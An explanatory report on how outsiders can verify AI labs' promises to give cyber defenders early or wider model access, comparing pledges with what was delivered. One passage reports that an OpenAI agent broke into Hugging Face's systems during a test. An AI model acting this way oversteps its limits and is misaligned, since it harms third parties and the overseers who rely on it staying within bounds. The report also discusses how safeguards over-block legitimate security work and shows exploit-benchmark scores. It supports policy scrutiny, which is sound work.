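# How outsiders can check whether AI labs keep their promises to put defense first when releasing models

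## What is a defense-first release commitment, and what would it mean to check one?

A defense-first release commitment is an AI developer's promise to give defenders tools, access or support before or alongside the wider release of a new model that could also help attackers. Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak, both from cybersecurity in 2026, are the main examples so far.

Firefox shows why it matters who gets a model first. In April 2026 Mozilla released a version of the browser with fixes for 271 vulnerabilities, which are software flaws that an attacker could use. Schneier on Security's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026) quotes a Mozilla post saying that an early version of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found them. (The word "zero-day" is better kept for a vulnerability that attackers already exploit when it becomes public.) If criminals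 had run the same model on the same code first, they would have known about these flaws before Mozilla did. In May 2026 Google reported that a criminal group had used AI to build a working exploit, code that turns a flaw into an attack, against a popular open-source administration tool. The group's own errors probably spoiled its plans, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026), and the vendor has since issued a patch.

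### From discovery to an installed patch

Several people have to act before finding a vulnerability makes anyone safer. *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, by CERT/CC, a coordination center at Carnegie Mellon University, describes the sequence. Someone finds the flaw and reports it privately to the vendor, or to a go-between if necessary. The vendor confirms that the report is right, ranks it against the others waiting, and builds and tests a patch. Then the flaw becomes public, and finally the people who run the software install the patch. CERT/CC also lists who does what in each phase, and only the people who run the software have a role in the last one.

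Publication usually includes a CVE record, a public entry with a standard number for one disclosed vulnerability. *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and four partner agencies, recommends that vendors publish these records promptly once they have confirmed and mitigated a flaw, including flaws they found themselves. Some vendors instead make a silent fix, meaning they repair the flaw but leave it out of the release notes. Users are far less likely to install such a fix, and outsiders have very little to count.

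A patch doesn't protect users until they install it, and releasing it can put them at greater risk in the meantime, because attackers can compare the old code with the new to work out what the flaw was. Language models have made this analysis very quick. In *Policy and Disclosure*, Silvanovich (2026) calls zero a reasonable, though imperfect, estimate of the time from patch to exploitation. She writes for Project Zero, a Google team that looks for vulnerabilities and reports them to vendors.

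Installing patches takes weeks. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) summarizes the telecom company's latest annual report on data breaches. Across 13,000 organizations, only 26% of the flaws on CISA's list of flaws that attackers are known to exploit had been fully fixed, down from 38% a year earlier. The median time to a full patch rose from 32 days to 43. The data end in October 2025, before the surge in AI-assisted discovery added to the load. Some of the delay is sensible, since a bad patch can break working systems. Ee and Kraprayoon (2026), in *Beyond Glasswing*, cite the faulty CrowdStrike update that disrupted airports in 2024.

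### The 90-day window

Coordinated disclosure means reporting a flaw privately and publishing it only after a fix or a set time, usually 90 days. Under Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, a vendor had 90 days to produce a patch, and Project Zero published the details 30 days after the patch came out. If the vendor produced no patch, Project Zero normally published on day 90. For flaws that attackers were already exploiting, the vendor had seven days. The deadline gave vendors time to work and kept them from delaying a fix indefinitely.

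That arrangement is changing. On November 13, 2026, Project Zero dropped the extra 30 days. It now publishes 90 days after the report whether or not a patch exists, and the period falls to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028. Three days later, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cut the company's own window to 30 days for high- and critical-severity flaws and 45 days for the rest, for reports made from January 1, 2027. The reasoning in both cases is that flaws no longer stay secret, because if one model can find a bug, another probably will too. CISA and its partners add an older concern, that an embargo with many participants is more likely to leak.

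The two policies differ on what happens after a patch. Silvanovich argues that a quiet period no longer means much when attackers can read the patch, and that it gives users a false sense of secrecy. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* keeps a 30-day wait before full technical details are published, so that users have time to install the patch. The wait presumably still helps against attackers who lack the skill or patience to work from the patch, but models are shrinking that group.

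Anthropic's new deadlines also do not cover candidate findings, which are possible vulnerabilities that a model has reported but no person has confirmed. A backlog of these could grow for months without triggering any deadline.

### Why the order matters, and who should come first

Giving attackers and defenders the same model on the same day favors attackers. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), a game-theoretic model of release decisions, explains why. A defender has to build and test a patch for a flaw, while an attacker only has to find a way to exploit it, so the same improvement in AI speeds up the attacker's whole job more than the defender's.

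Suppose, using invented numbers, that a defender needs 10 days to find a flaw and 30 more to build, test and install a patch, while an attacker needs the same 10 days to find it and 5 more to write an exploit. A new model then cuts the time to find the flaw to one day for both. The defender's total falls from 40 days to 31 and the attacker's from 15 to 6, so the defender becomes about 1.3 times as fast and the attacker 2.5 times as fast. If defenders get the model 25 days before attackers do, the patch is installed on the day the exploit is ready.

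*The Oracle's Gambit* models a game in which the developer first chooses a release strategy, and an attacker and a defender then play against each other with whatever the developer gave them. Early release to defenders is the developer's best choice in 80–95% of the simulated cases. That figure deserves some caution because the inputs came from a structured estimation exercise with language models rather than from measured attacks. The argument about extra steps does not depend on the figure.

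*Asymmetry by Design* (2025), from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, gives the fullest account of how a developer might favor defenders. It calls the strategy differential access, which means shaping who can use advanced cyber capabilities so that defenders have the advantage. It describes three approaches, each more restrictive than the last.

| Approach | Suitable for | Who gets access | Main cost |
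|---|---|---|---|
| Promote Access | Lower-risk capabilities, such as those that open models already have | Everyone, with active help for the defenders who matter most | Attackers get it too, and nobody oversees its use |
| Manage Access | Medium- and higher-risk capabilities | Tiers: most for major software suppliers and security firms, less for other trusted users, a guarded version for the rest | Complex to run, slow for legitimate users |
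| Deny by Default | The highest risks, such as giving a criminal group the skills of a nation-state | A few vetted defenders; at the extreme, only the developer and governments | Most defenders are unprepared if an attacker steals or builds something similar |

The choice between them depends on what the model can do, who the defenders are, and what the developer wants to achieve. To rate a model's capabilities, IAPS borrows a scale from the UK AI Security Institute that runs from 0 (no cyber skill) to 6 (the skill of a well-resourced state), and uses the model's highest score in any area. Defenders differ in maturity, roughly whether they can use a powerful tool safely, and in criticality, how much damage would follow if they were compromised. A maker of operating systems ranks high on both, while a small business ranks low on both and may get nothing directly, although it benefits when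 its suppliers fix their software.

Throughout the framework, the principle is that defenders should have the advantage, even under Deny by Default. Denying everyone access does not stop a hostile state from building its own model or stealing one, and it leaves defenders weaker when that happens. IAPS calls this an "offensive overhang". But the principle is advice, and the framework allows for a developer that gives no outside defenders access. One of its examples of a capability that calls for Deny by Default is a system that finds and exploits flaws fast enough to make the current disclosure process obsolete. That was hypothetical in 2025, but it seems much less remote after the November 2026 policy changes.

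IAPS offers all this as flexible guidance that developers can combine as they see fit. This is reasonable for a planning tool, but a developer could follow the framework faithfully without promising anything an outsider could test.

### Three questions that people confuse

Arguments about these promises often confuse three questions, which are whether the developer kept its promise, whether keeping it helped defenders, and whether the promise was a good one. The answers can differ. For example, a lab could keep a promise to give fifty companies a model 90 days before general release (when ordinary customers can use it), but help hardly anyone because most of those companies never used it.

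To check whether a lab kept its promise, an outsider needs the text of the promise as it stood when the lab made it, the date each defender could first use the model, and the date of general release. It also helps to know whether defenders got the capability the lab described or a weaker version. If the lab promised money, there should be payment records. The check does not cover what the early access or money achieved.

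Anthropic's November announcement is a small example. The company acknowledged that some serious flaws it had reported more than 90 days earlier were still unpublished, past the deadline in its own policy, and it gave the maintainers another 30 days. The dates are clear, but whether Anthropic broke a promise is debatable, because the policy, at least in its current text, describes its timelines as targets and allows exceptions.

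It is harder to check whether keeping the promise helped, because that depends on what would have happened otherwise. Counting the flaws that firms found during the head start, the time between defenders' first access and general release, is not enough, because the same firms might have found some of them with older models. Mozilla, for example, had already fixed 22 Firefox bugs with the help of Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model. Comparing firms that had early access with firms that did not gives better evidence. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) makes this comparison using publicly disclosed vulnerabilities.

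The evidence should also cover whether patches were installed, though even whether a flaw has been "fixed" can be hard to establish. Silvanovich reports that Project Zero often has to go back to a vendor several times before the two agree that a fix is complete, and agreement is especially difficult for code that the vendor never ships to users. The team no longer makes its publication dates depend on whether a fix is complete. If the specialists who found a flaw cannot easily tell whether it is fixed, a member of the public has little chance of checking a company's total of "fixed" flaws.

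Ee and Kraprayoon add that hospitals, utilities and ports often lack the staff to turn access to a model into protection, and that a head start is wasted unless someone builds tools these organizations can use and delivers them. Outsiders can therefore learn little about these organizations from evidence about large technology firms.

To judge whether the promise was a good one, an outsider has to compare it with the alternatives. Perhaps a wider release would have helped more defenders, or a longer delay would have stopped more attacks. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), which models the decision to release a model's weights for anyone to download, lists some of what a reviewer would need to know:

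- how long excluded defenders would take to find an adequate substitute, and what it would cost them
- how much time passes between access to a model and working protection
- how much harm would come from attackers whom only an easy public release would enable
- how often the provider's safeguards block legitimate defensive work

Much of this is about people who never had access to the model, so it won't appear in any access log. An auditor could check the inputs to such a judgment but would struggle to certify the judgment itself.

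There are also serious arguments against holding a model back. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) grants that a closed model can reduce misuse, but warns that its benefits may be narrow, hard for others to reproduce, and dependent on the vendor's private decisions about who gets access. It favors schemes that verify defenders' identities and admit many more of them. Ee and Kraprayoon estimate that open-weight models have lagged the best closed ones by about eight months, so holding a model back gives defenders months at most, unless that lag grows.

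### Transparency, verification and attestation

A company is transparent when it publishes what it did. Verification also requires that an outsider can test what the company published, preferably against something the company does not control. An attestation is a signed document in which an outside party states that a specific claim is true and identifies the evidence it examined. Attestations are most useful where the public cannot see that evidence.

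The Firefox figure falls somewhere between these. If Anthropic alone had announced that its model found 271 flaws, the public would have had only transparency. Mozilla announced it too, and Mozilla knows its own code and had to fix it, which makes the number much more believable. But Mozilla was working with Anthropic, and its blog post *The zero-days are numbered*, which triumphantly declares that defenders can now win "decisively", is not a signed statement with evidence attached. Mozilla can also speak only for Firefox, and has no way of knowing when every other defender got the model.

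Ee and Kraprayoon point out that restricted access makes checking harder, because outsiders who cannot use a model cannot easily test its developer's claims about it. Some of the secrecy is legitimate, since publishing an unpatched flaw helps attackers. A lab whose model has found a thousand such flaws therefore cannot publish the list as proof.

This justifies less secrecy than a lab might like. In July 2025 Project Zero began a trial in which it publishes a few facts within about a week of reporting a flaw: the vendor, the affected product, the date of the report and the date the deadline expires (Willis, 2025). It holds back technical details and exploit code until the deadline, according to iTnews' *Google's Project Zero to make faster vulnerability announcements*. An AI lab could do much the same for the flaws its models find. Or it could publish a hash commitment, a short code computed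 from a document, to show later that it has not altered the document.

The danger of unpatched flaws also doesn't explain why a lab would hide the dates when defenders got access, since those dates are of little use to someone attacking a browser or a bank. Publishing defenders' names is riskier, because *Asymmetry by Design* warns that defenders with access to the most powerful models become valuable targets themselves. But a lab could publish the dates and the number of defenders, and show the names only to an auditor.

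## What have the labs promised defenders, and what did they deliver?

Anthropic and OpenAI at first took different approaches to favoring defenders. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a few dozen organizations a model that nobody else could use. OpenAI put its new model on general sale and offered vetted defenders a version that refused fewer requests. By October Anthropic had largely adopted OpenAI's approach. Neither company told defenders in its main announcements how long a head start they would have. Their promises mostly cover who gets access, what they may do with it, and who pays.

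### Project Glasswing

Anthropic launched Glasswing on April 7. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names Anthropic and eleven outside partners as founding organizations. The partners were seven technology companies (Microsoft, Google, Apple, Amazon Web Services, NVIDIA, Cisco and Broadcom), the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source software. Over 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access to the model, Claude Mythos Preview.

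The smallest promise is the easiest to check. Anthropic committed to donate $4 million and named the recipients: $2.5 million for Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, two open-source security efforts, through the Linux Foundation, and $1.5 million for the Apache Software Foundation. It wrote in April that it had already made the gifts, which outsiders can check by asking the recipients.

The larger sum was "up to $100M in usage credits" for the model. "Up to" makes this a ceiling, so Anthropic would technically keep the promise even if partners used only a tenth of the credits. Once the credits ran out, partners would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (tokens are the word fragments that AI companies bill by). At those prices, $100 million buys 4 trillion input tokens or 800 billion output tokens. The cost to Anthropic is presumably lower, since its prices should include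 a margin. Anthropic did not give a figure for the credits used in its May, June or August updates.

Anthropic also promised to "report publicly on what we've learned" within 90 days, by July 6, along with whatever fixes and improvements it could disclose. It published an initial update on May 22, day 45, with lessons, totals of flaws found and fixed, and advice on faster patching that the company described as not new. The update keeps the promise as worded, but it covers only the first half of the period, and no separate report seems to have followed by July 6.

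In the same update, Anthropic promised "much more detail" once users had widely installed the patches. It set no date, and it will decide when the patches are installed widely enough. Anthropic also opened a public ledger of disclosed flaws on May 22 but then left it unchanged for about three months, according to *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026).

The record does not include the day each partner first used the model. Anthropic said in April that many partners had already had it for several weeks, so counting from April 7 understates their head start and makes Anthropic look slightly less generous than it was.

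### The general release of June 9

In April, Anthropic wrote, "We do not plan to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available." It eventually aimed to let users deploy models of the same class safely, after it had built safeguards to block the most dangerous outputs. On May 22 it repeated this condition, saying that a general release would come "once we've developed the far stronger safeguards we need". On June 2, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) said that neither the company nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had such safeguards yet.

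A week later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to everyone. Its guardrails sent certain kinds of query, including those on cybersecurity and biology, to another model, Opus 4.8, instead, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Anthropic released the same model to a small group of defenders as Claude Mythos 5, with some of those safeguards removed.

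This probably did not break the wording of Anthropic's promise. Mythos Preview itself never went on general sale, and the condition about safeguards let Anthropic decide when they were good enough. But the announcements contain no test that the safeguards had to pass, and it is hard to see from them how the company went from having no adequate safeguards to a general release in seven days.

The most likely explanation is that Fable 5's safeguards were much cruder than the ones Anthropic had in mind on June 2. Anthropic had said the hard problem was making safeguards both strong and precise, so that they stop attacks without stopping defensive work. Blocking cybersecurity requests wholesale doesn't require precision. Dianne Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, more or less confirmed this in Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), where she describes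 the launch as deliberately conservative and accepts that Fable 5 would block some legitimate security work.

Ordinary defenders therefore gained little on June 9. If the blocks worked, the roughly 150 organizations that Anthropic had added to Glasswing on June 2 kept an advantage over attackers who had only Fable 5. If attackers could get around the blocks, these organizations had a lead of at most a week, and perhaps none, because each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it could use the model.

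### From a partner list to an application form

Glasswing had no general application process in its first two months. Axios reported on June 9 that organizations had spent that time lobbying Anthropic for access, and that the company was working on a formal program but had no timeline for it. Open-source maintainers, however, could apply through a separate program, Claude for Open Source.

The formal program grew out of the Cyber Verification Program, which Anthropic had started by May 22 for its less powerful Opus and Sonnet models. Security professionals show who they are and what work they do, and Anthropic relaxes some of the safeguards for them. In August, Anthropic promised in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) to widen the program "in the coming weeks" and to add access to Mythos-class models after that. It did both on October 6, about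 six and a half weeks later, making this one of the few promises from 2026 with such a clear outcome.

The program now has three tiers, and existing Glasswing members move to the highest. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* allows the company to narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies.

According to the October announcement, every tier includes Anthropic's most capable models "and new models moving forward". This is close to a standing promise to defenders, but it doesn't include early access. A verified defender gets a less restricted model than the public does, possibly on the same day. That still counts as a defense-first release commitment, but it drops the early access that made Glasswing unusual.

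Anthropic has also tried to help defenders who don't have direct access to the model. Claude Security is a tool that scans a customer's code for vulnerabilities and suggests patches. It entered public beta for Enterprise plan customers in the spring, and its scans have run on Mythos 5 since August 21. Customers see the findings but cannot prompt the model themselves. Anthropic reasons that direct access is the dangerous part, because someone who can only receive a patch cannot ask for an exploit. It is working with security companies to put Mythos 5 inside their products on the same principle. This approach could reach many more organizations than the tiers do, although Claude Security customers pay ordinary usage rates.

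Two smaller promises are harder to check. In August Anthropic announced a Defender Advantage Fund, with $35 million in credits for groups that help open-source projects find and fix flaws. It planned to start with a few large pilot grants and named no recipients at launch. In May it had committed to scanning any open-source package it adopts for its own use in future. Outsiders would need a list of the packages Anthropic uses to check whether it does this.

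### OpenAI's tiers

OpenAI has presented its approach as the more democratic one. In *Daybreak* (June 2026), it wrote that "frontier defensive capabilities should not be concentrated in the hands of a few." Its access program, Trusted Access for Cyber, checks defenders' identities and then makes the model refuse them less often.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (May 7, 2026) describes three levels of access. OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 to the public two weeks earlier. Ordinary users got it with standard safeguards, while vetted defenders got the same model with fewer refusals. A smaller group, responsible for critical infrastructure, could now preview GPT-5.5-Cyber, which was even more permissive. In OpenAI's example, the standard model refused to write an exploit for a publicly known flaw in React, a widely used web framework. The version for vetted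 defenders wrote one for testing, but only GPT-5.5-Cyber would try it on a live target.

OpenAI did not expect this first Cyber model to be much more capable than the public one, and the public had GPT-5.5 about two weeks before anyone outside the company's testing had GPT-5.5-Cyber. Defenders thus got no head start in capability. Instead, the Cyber model let them do some security work that the public model would refuse. This matters because a tester can do little with a model that refuses to test a flaw. But it favors defenders only if the standard safeguards stop attackers, which Anthropic also assumed with Fable 5.

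Later Cyber models refused less of the work and were also better at it. OpenAI released the full version of GPT-5.5-Cyber to trusted defenders on June 22. It turned known vulnerabilities into working exploits in 39.5% of the tasks on a test called ExploitGym, against 25.95% for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.6-Cyber followed on August 10. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that this model completed 95.0% of a set of advanced requests, such as building chains of exploits, while the general-purpose GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5%. Those figures reflect how often the models refuse more than how capable they are. On another OpenAI test, which involved finding flaws and writing them up, GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse than Sol, which OpenAI attributes to shorter reports.

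The access program is now part of Daybreak, which OpenAI introduced in May as the name for its cyber defense work. In August, OpenAI divided Daybreak into two tiers. Daybreak Blue gives defenders the general models without some of the usual safeguards, and Daybreak Red gives them the Cyber models. The gap between the two tiers is wide. Even with Blue access, Sol completed only 2.0% of the advanced requests.

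| Tier | Who can apply | Work it is meant for | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Organizations and individuals on paid plans | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | Review target of two days |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organizations | Authorized simulated attacks, exploit development | Up to 75 users; target of two weeks, currently longer because of demand |
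| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organizations, reviewed together with the US government | High-risk testing of critical systems such as power grids | Up to 25 users; no review target |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Organizations and individuals | Code review, incident response, finding vulnerabilities and checking patches | Identity checks, monitoring; hardware security keys for individual accounts |
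| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Organizations and individuals | Advanced vulnerability research, exploit development, simulated attacks | As for Blue, with separate approval |

OpenAI also runs Patch the Planet, a program for open-source software that it founded with the security firm Trail of Bits in June. OpenAI pays security researchers to confirm flaws and test patches before anything reaches the volunteers who maintain a project. This is a sensible response to a problem Anthropic had run into, when some maintainers asked it to report flaws more slowly because they could not keep up.

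Participating projects get ChatGPT Pro subscriptions, usage credits and "conditional access" to Codex Security, OpenAI's tool for finding and fixing flaws. More than 30 projects, including cURL, Go and Python, had agreed to take part at launch. By August, OpenAI listed 41 projects under review and valued its credits and direct support for open-source security at $17 million.

### How OpenAI counts a billion dollars

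OpenAI made the largest promise of the year on September 3. Its *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) commits $1 billion to help organizations that protect essential services and have little money for security. It gives priority to water and electricity operators, state and local governments, smaller banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers, starting in the United States.

OpenAI's $1 billion commitment is in kind rather than cash. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts $1bn behind cyber defence for water utilities and community banks* describes it as credits, access and training, and OpenAI offers "$1 billion in Daybreak credits" in a banner on its *Daybreak* page. OpenAI's announcement describes the sum inconsistently, as subsidized access, training, technical support and partnerships in one place and as just "subsidized Daybreak access" in another. It would help to know how much of the total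 is training, which is probably what a small utility needs most.

OpenAI does not say whether it counts credits at list price, or how it counts subsidized use. Suppose a water utility uses $100,000 worth of Daybreak at list price and OpenAI charges it half. OpenAI could count $100,000 toward the pledge (the value of the service), $50,000 (the discount), or some other figure based on its computing costs. Under the first method, a billion-dollar pledge with a 50% discount would save defenders $500 million, compared with the full $1 billion under the second.

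The 50% figure comes from a discount OpenAI announced a week after the pledge. Every verified government body in the US could have Daybreak Blue at half the commercial price, and Red at the standard price. OpenAI said the offer builds on its billion-dollar commitment but did not make clear whether the discounts count toward it.

The period is clearer, since OpenAI is "targeting it to be consumed over the next six months", which means by about March 3, 2027. But a target is weaker than a deadline, and meeting this one depends on demand. OpenAI had approved about 2,000 organizations and workspaces for Daybreak by September. If they shared the $1 billion equally, each would have to use $500,000 worth in six months. A large security company might manage that, but a rural water utility with one part-time IT person would not. The only comparable earlier effort mentioned in the announcement, an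 offer to US water systems after a series of attacks, was for up to $1 million.

OpenAI seems to be aware of the difficulty. It is running a pilot with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC), which supports thousands of public bodies, that gives an "initial group" of water and public-sector defenders guided training and hands-on help along with the model. It also announced more than 35 security products and services from other companies that use its cyber models. Both should help with the shortage of skilled staff that Ee and Kraprayoon warned about, though a pilot of this size is a small part of a billion dollars.

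The pledge entitles no individual defender to anything. OpenAI's form, *Apply for Daybreak access credits*, states that applying "does not guarantee eligibility, funding, model access" or a timeline. By early December the six months were about half over, and OpenAI does not appear to have published how much defenders had used.

OpenAI announced the pledge on the same day as GPT-6 Astra, a model it rated Critical for cyber capability under its own safety rules, the Preparedness Framework. The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026) also reports that OpenAI was under scrutiny at the time because one of its agents had broken into the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face during a test in July. Defenders could not apply for the money until launch day, so it gave them no head start on Astra. It might still help them prepare for whatever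 comes next, including other companies' models.

### The August letter and the other developers

*OpenAI Pledges $1bn to Bring its AI Cybersecurity Tools to Essential* (Coker, 2026) reports that more than 100 companies published a joint letter about cyber defense on August 27, a week before the pledge. The signers included OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and Google's parent company Alphabet. By September 3, OpenAI counted more than 150 organizations.

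OpenAI's letter *A call for collective action on cyber defense* contains no measurable target. The signers call on frontier AI companies to "provide responsible model access, significant funding, training, and hands-on support", especially for critical infrastructure, but they don't specify an amount of money, a number of defenders to reach or a date. They also don't say whether defenders should get access before anyone else.

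The letter's signers want progress judged by how many organizations are protected, how quickly defenders contain attacks, and whether fixes work. These are good measures, better than the number of flaws found. But they appear in the part addressed to cybersecurity companies and technology partners, not the part for AI developers, and the letter sets no targets for them. A lab could sign the letter and do nothing without breaching any specific commitment.

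Google, Microsoft and Amazon made their clearest commitments in this record as recipients and distributors. All three were Glasswing launch partners and sell access to Claude through their cloud services. Neither being a partner in Anthropic's program nor signing the letter obliges Google to give defenders early access to Gemini. The letter also doesn't show what these companies, Meta, xAI or the developers of open-weight models may have promised separately about their own releases.

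Open-weight developers would have fewer ways to promise to put defense first. They could not copy the permission tiers that Anthropic and OpenAI use, which give vetted users a more permissive version and keep the safeguards on for everyone else, because anyone who downloads a model can strip its safeguards out. They could still give defenders the model some weeks before publishing it, or pay for their security work.

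### The executive order of June 2

A few hours after Anthropic announced that it was expanding Glasswing, President Trump signed an executive order on AI security that set up the US government's own access scheme. Under the order, which CyberScoop called "scaled-back", developers can voluntarily give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days, and trusted partners then get early access.

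This is the only arrangement here that sets a sequence, with the government first, then selected defenders, then everyone else. But developers can decline to take part, and "up to 30 days" is a maximum, so a developer could comply by giving the government two days. The order also sets no minimum period for defenders.

The order may matter more through the habits it creates. On June 22 OpenAI said it was working with two White House offices to implement the order, and that a government center had tested GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5-Cyber before release. Anthropic reviews every application for its highest tier together with the US government. Some decisions about who counts as a trusted defender now involve officials as well as the company, which makes them harder for outsiders to check because they would need records from both.

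### Who was left out

Glasswing had about 200 members after the June expansion. When it announced the expansion, Anthropic estimated that "hundreds of thousands" of organizations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. By that estimate, Glasswing included at most about one in a thousand of them.

Anthropic chose partners mainly by how much damage a successful attack could do. For most of the new partners, it estimated that a major attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people. This is a reasonable way to ration a dangerous model, but it favors companies whose software many others depend on and rules out nearly every local utility, hospital and town government, however badly they need help. In June, Anthropic added organizations in power, water and healthcare, but many of the newcomers were vendors whose code others rely on.

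Suppliers' fixes only partly protect these small organizations. The August letter's signers blamed not only bugs but also misconfigured systems, weak passwords and other weak login methods, and excessive permissions. A software company can't fix those other problems for a water utility by patching its own code. When OpenAI helped water systems after the attacks, part of the work was reviewing how the utilities had configured their equipment.

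By December, small defenders were better off. Both companies accept applications from individuals as well as organizations, and Anthropic aims to answer requests for its lowest tier within two days. The remaining barriers are mostly proof and money. Anthropic requires a paid plan, and individuals must show government photo identification and cannot go beyond the lowest tier. To get Red Team Access, a small security-testing firm without credentials such as a recent credit for finding a published flaw needs at least a year in business, two testers with recognized certificates, and evidence of recent work. An honest new firm might not qualify. The companies reasonably argue that attackers would otherwise apply too.

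Geography is a further barrier. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026), the June expansion of Glasswing covered organizations in more than 15 countries, and the Financial Times reported that these included NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. OpenAI's June list of new government partnerships included Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and EU institutions, but no country in Africa, Latin America or South Asia. Its billion-dollar pledge started with the US, with partner countries to follow "in the coming weeks". Anthropic said it intended to extend its geographical reach much further. Neither company listed the countries or gave a date, so a defender in Nairobi or Dhaka has little basis for checking whether they follow through.

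### Promises against deliveries

| Date (2026) | Promise | Beneficiaries | Deadline or way out | Delivered by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 7 | Anthropic: "up to $100M in usage credits" | Glasswing partners | A ceiling, with no minimum | Access and some credits; no total for use in the main updates |
| April 7 | Anthropic: $4 million in donations | Open-source security groups | None needed | Paid, according to Anthropic |
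| April 7 | Anthropic: public report on lessons and fixes | Everyone | 90 days (July 6); only what it "can" disclose | Initial update on May 22 |
| May 22 | Anthropic: general release of Mythos-class models only after "far stronger safeguards" | Everyone | Anthropic judges the safeguards | Fable 5 on June 9, with cybersecurity requests blocked |
| June 2 | Anthropic: Glasswing access for about 150 more organizations | Mostly critical infrastructure and its suppliers | Each must first meet security requirements | Expansion announced; unclear how many met the requirements, or when |
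| August 21 | Anthropic: wider Cyber Verification Program, then Mythos access | Vetted defenders | "In the coming weeks" | Three tiers, including Mythos models, on October 6 |
| August 21 | Anthropic: $35 million in credits | Groups securing open-source software | No date for spending it | Fund launched; no recipients named at launch |
| May 7 | OpenAI: broader trusted access "over time" | Vetted defenders | No date or number | About 2,000 approved organizations and workspaces by September |
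| June 22 | OpenAI: expert help, credits and tools through Patch the Planet | Open-source projects | Some access is conditional | 41 projects under review by August |
| August 27 | Joint letter: model access, "significant funding", training and support | Defenders, especially of critical infrastructure | No sum, number or date | Nothing specific enough to check |
| September 3 | OpenAI: $1 billion in subsidized access and support | Under-resourced defenders, US first | Six-month target; no guarantee to applicants | Applications open and MS-ISAC pilot announced; no usage total apparent |

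## How can such a promise be written so that an outsider can test it?

Outsiders could settle a few of the promises of 2026, such as Anthropic's $4 million in donations, because the text gave an amount, a recipient or a date. Most of the others leave room for argument. A fair test of the wording is whether two strangers, given the same text and the same evidence, would agree on whether the company had kept its promise. To pass, a defense-first release commitment needs eight parts:

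- Trigger: which capability brings the promise into force, and which test measures it
- Duty: what the developer must then provide
- Beneficiaries: who gets it, and at least how many of them
- Minimum head start: a number of days, with the event that starts the count and the event that ends it
- Release condition: what must be true before general release
- Evidence: what the developer will publish, and when
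- Exceptions: when the developer may depart from the promise, and how it must announce that
- Decider: who rules on the trigger, the release condition and the exceptions

Glasswing had a duty and some named beneficiaries. It had no minimum head start, and Anthropic was the decider throughout.

### Triggers, and what if-then commitments leave out

AI companies already have a format for the trigger and the duty, called an if-then commitment. It has the form "if a model has capability X, then safeguards Y must be in place". The developer delays release, or even development, until they are. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, explains it in a primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. He calls the capability a tripwire, and his main example is the ability to guide a malicious person through making a chemical or biological weapon.

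Testers can't easily tell whether a model has reached that tripwire. Ideally, they would give novices a model and basic equipment and see whether they built a weapon more often than a control group did, but nobody can run that experiment. Testers use easier tasks instead, such as biology questions. A model that fails them is probably far from the tripwire, but one that passes may or may not have reached it, so developers leave a buffer and act early. Cybersecurity is easier to test because a tester can let a model attack a copy of a real program and see whether the exploit works.

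METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the safety policies of twelve developers, most of which follow the if-then pattern. Nine have capability thresholds, all twelve describe safeguards for deployment, and nine have conditions for halting a release. But none of METR's nine common elements is a list of what the company will publish to show that it met its conditions. The closest element is accountability, which METR describes as intentions to set up internal and external oversight. None of the elements covers giving defenders time to prepare.

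A company may publish a threshold and still base its decision on something else. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 sorts models into two tiers of cyber risk. A Tier 1 model gives meaningful help with known kinds of attack but still needs people for large operations, while a Tier 2 model can run whole operations alone and invent new methods. Anthropic put Mythos 5 in the lower tier but says it has "chosen to deploy additional mitigations" because the model scored so well. That was probably wise, but someone who knew only the tiers could not have predicted it, and a company can drop restrictions that it added at its own discretion.

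A better trigger would be a score on a named test, and the choice of test matters. The system card has results for Opus 4.8, which was on general sale, and for the two Mythos models, which Anthropic restricted. A useful trigger has to fall between Opus 4.8's score and those of the Mythos models.

| Test, with safeguards off | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: reproduces a known flaw from a description | 78.1% | 83.1% | 83.8% |
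| OSS-Fuzz: finds a flaw and gains at least the power to write to memory | 18.2% | 31.1% | 32.4% |
| ExploitBench: share of the steps toward a full exploit of Chrome's V8 engine | 40% | 69% | 78% |
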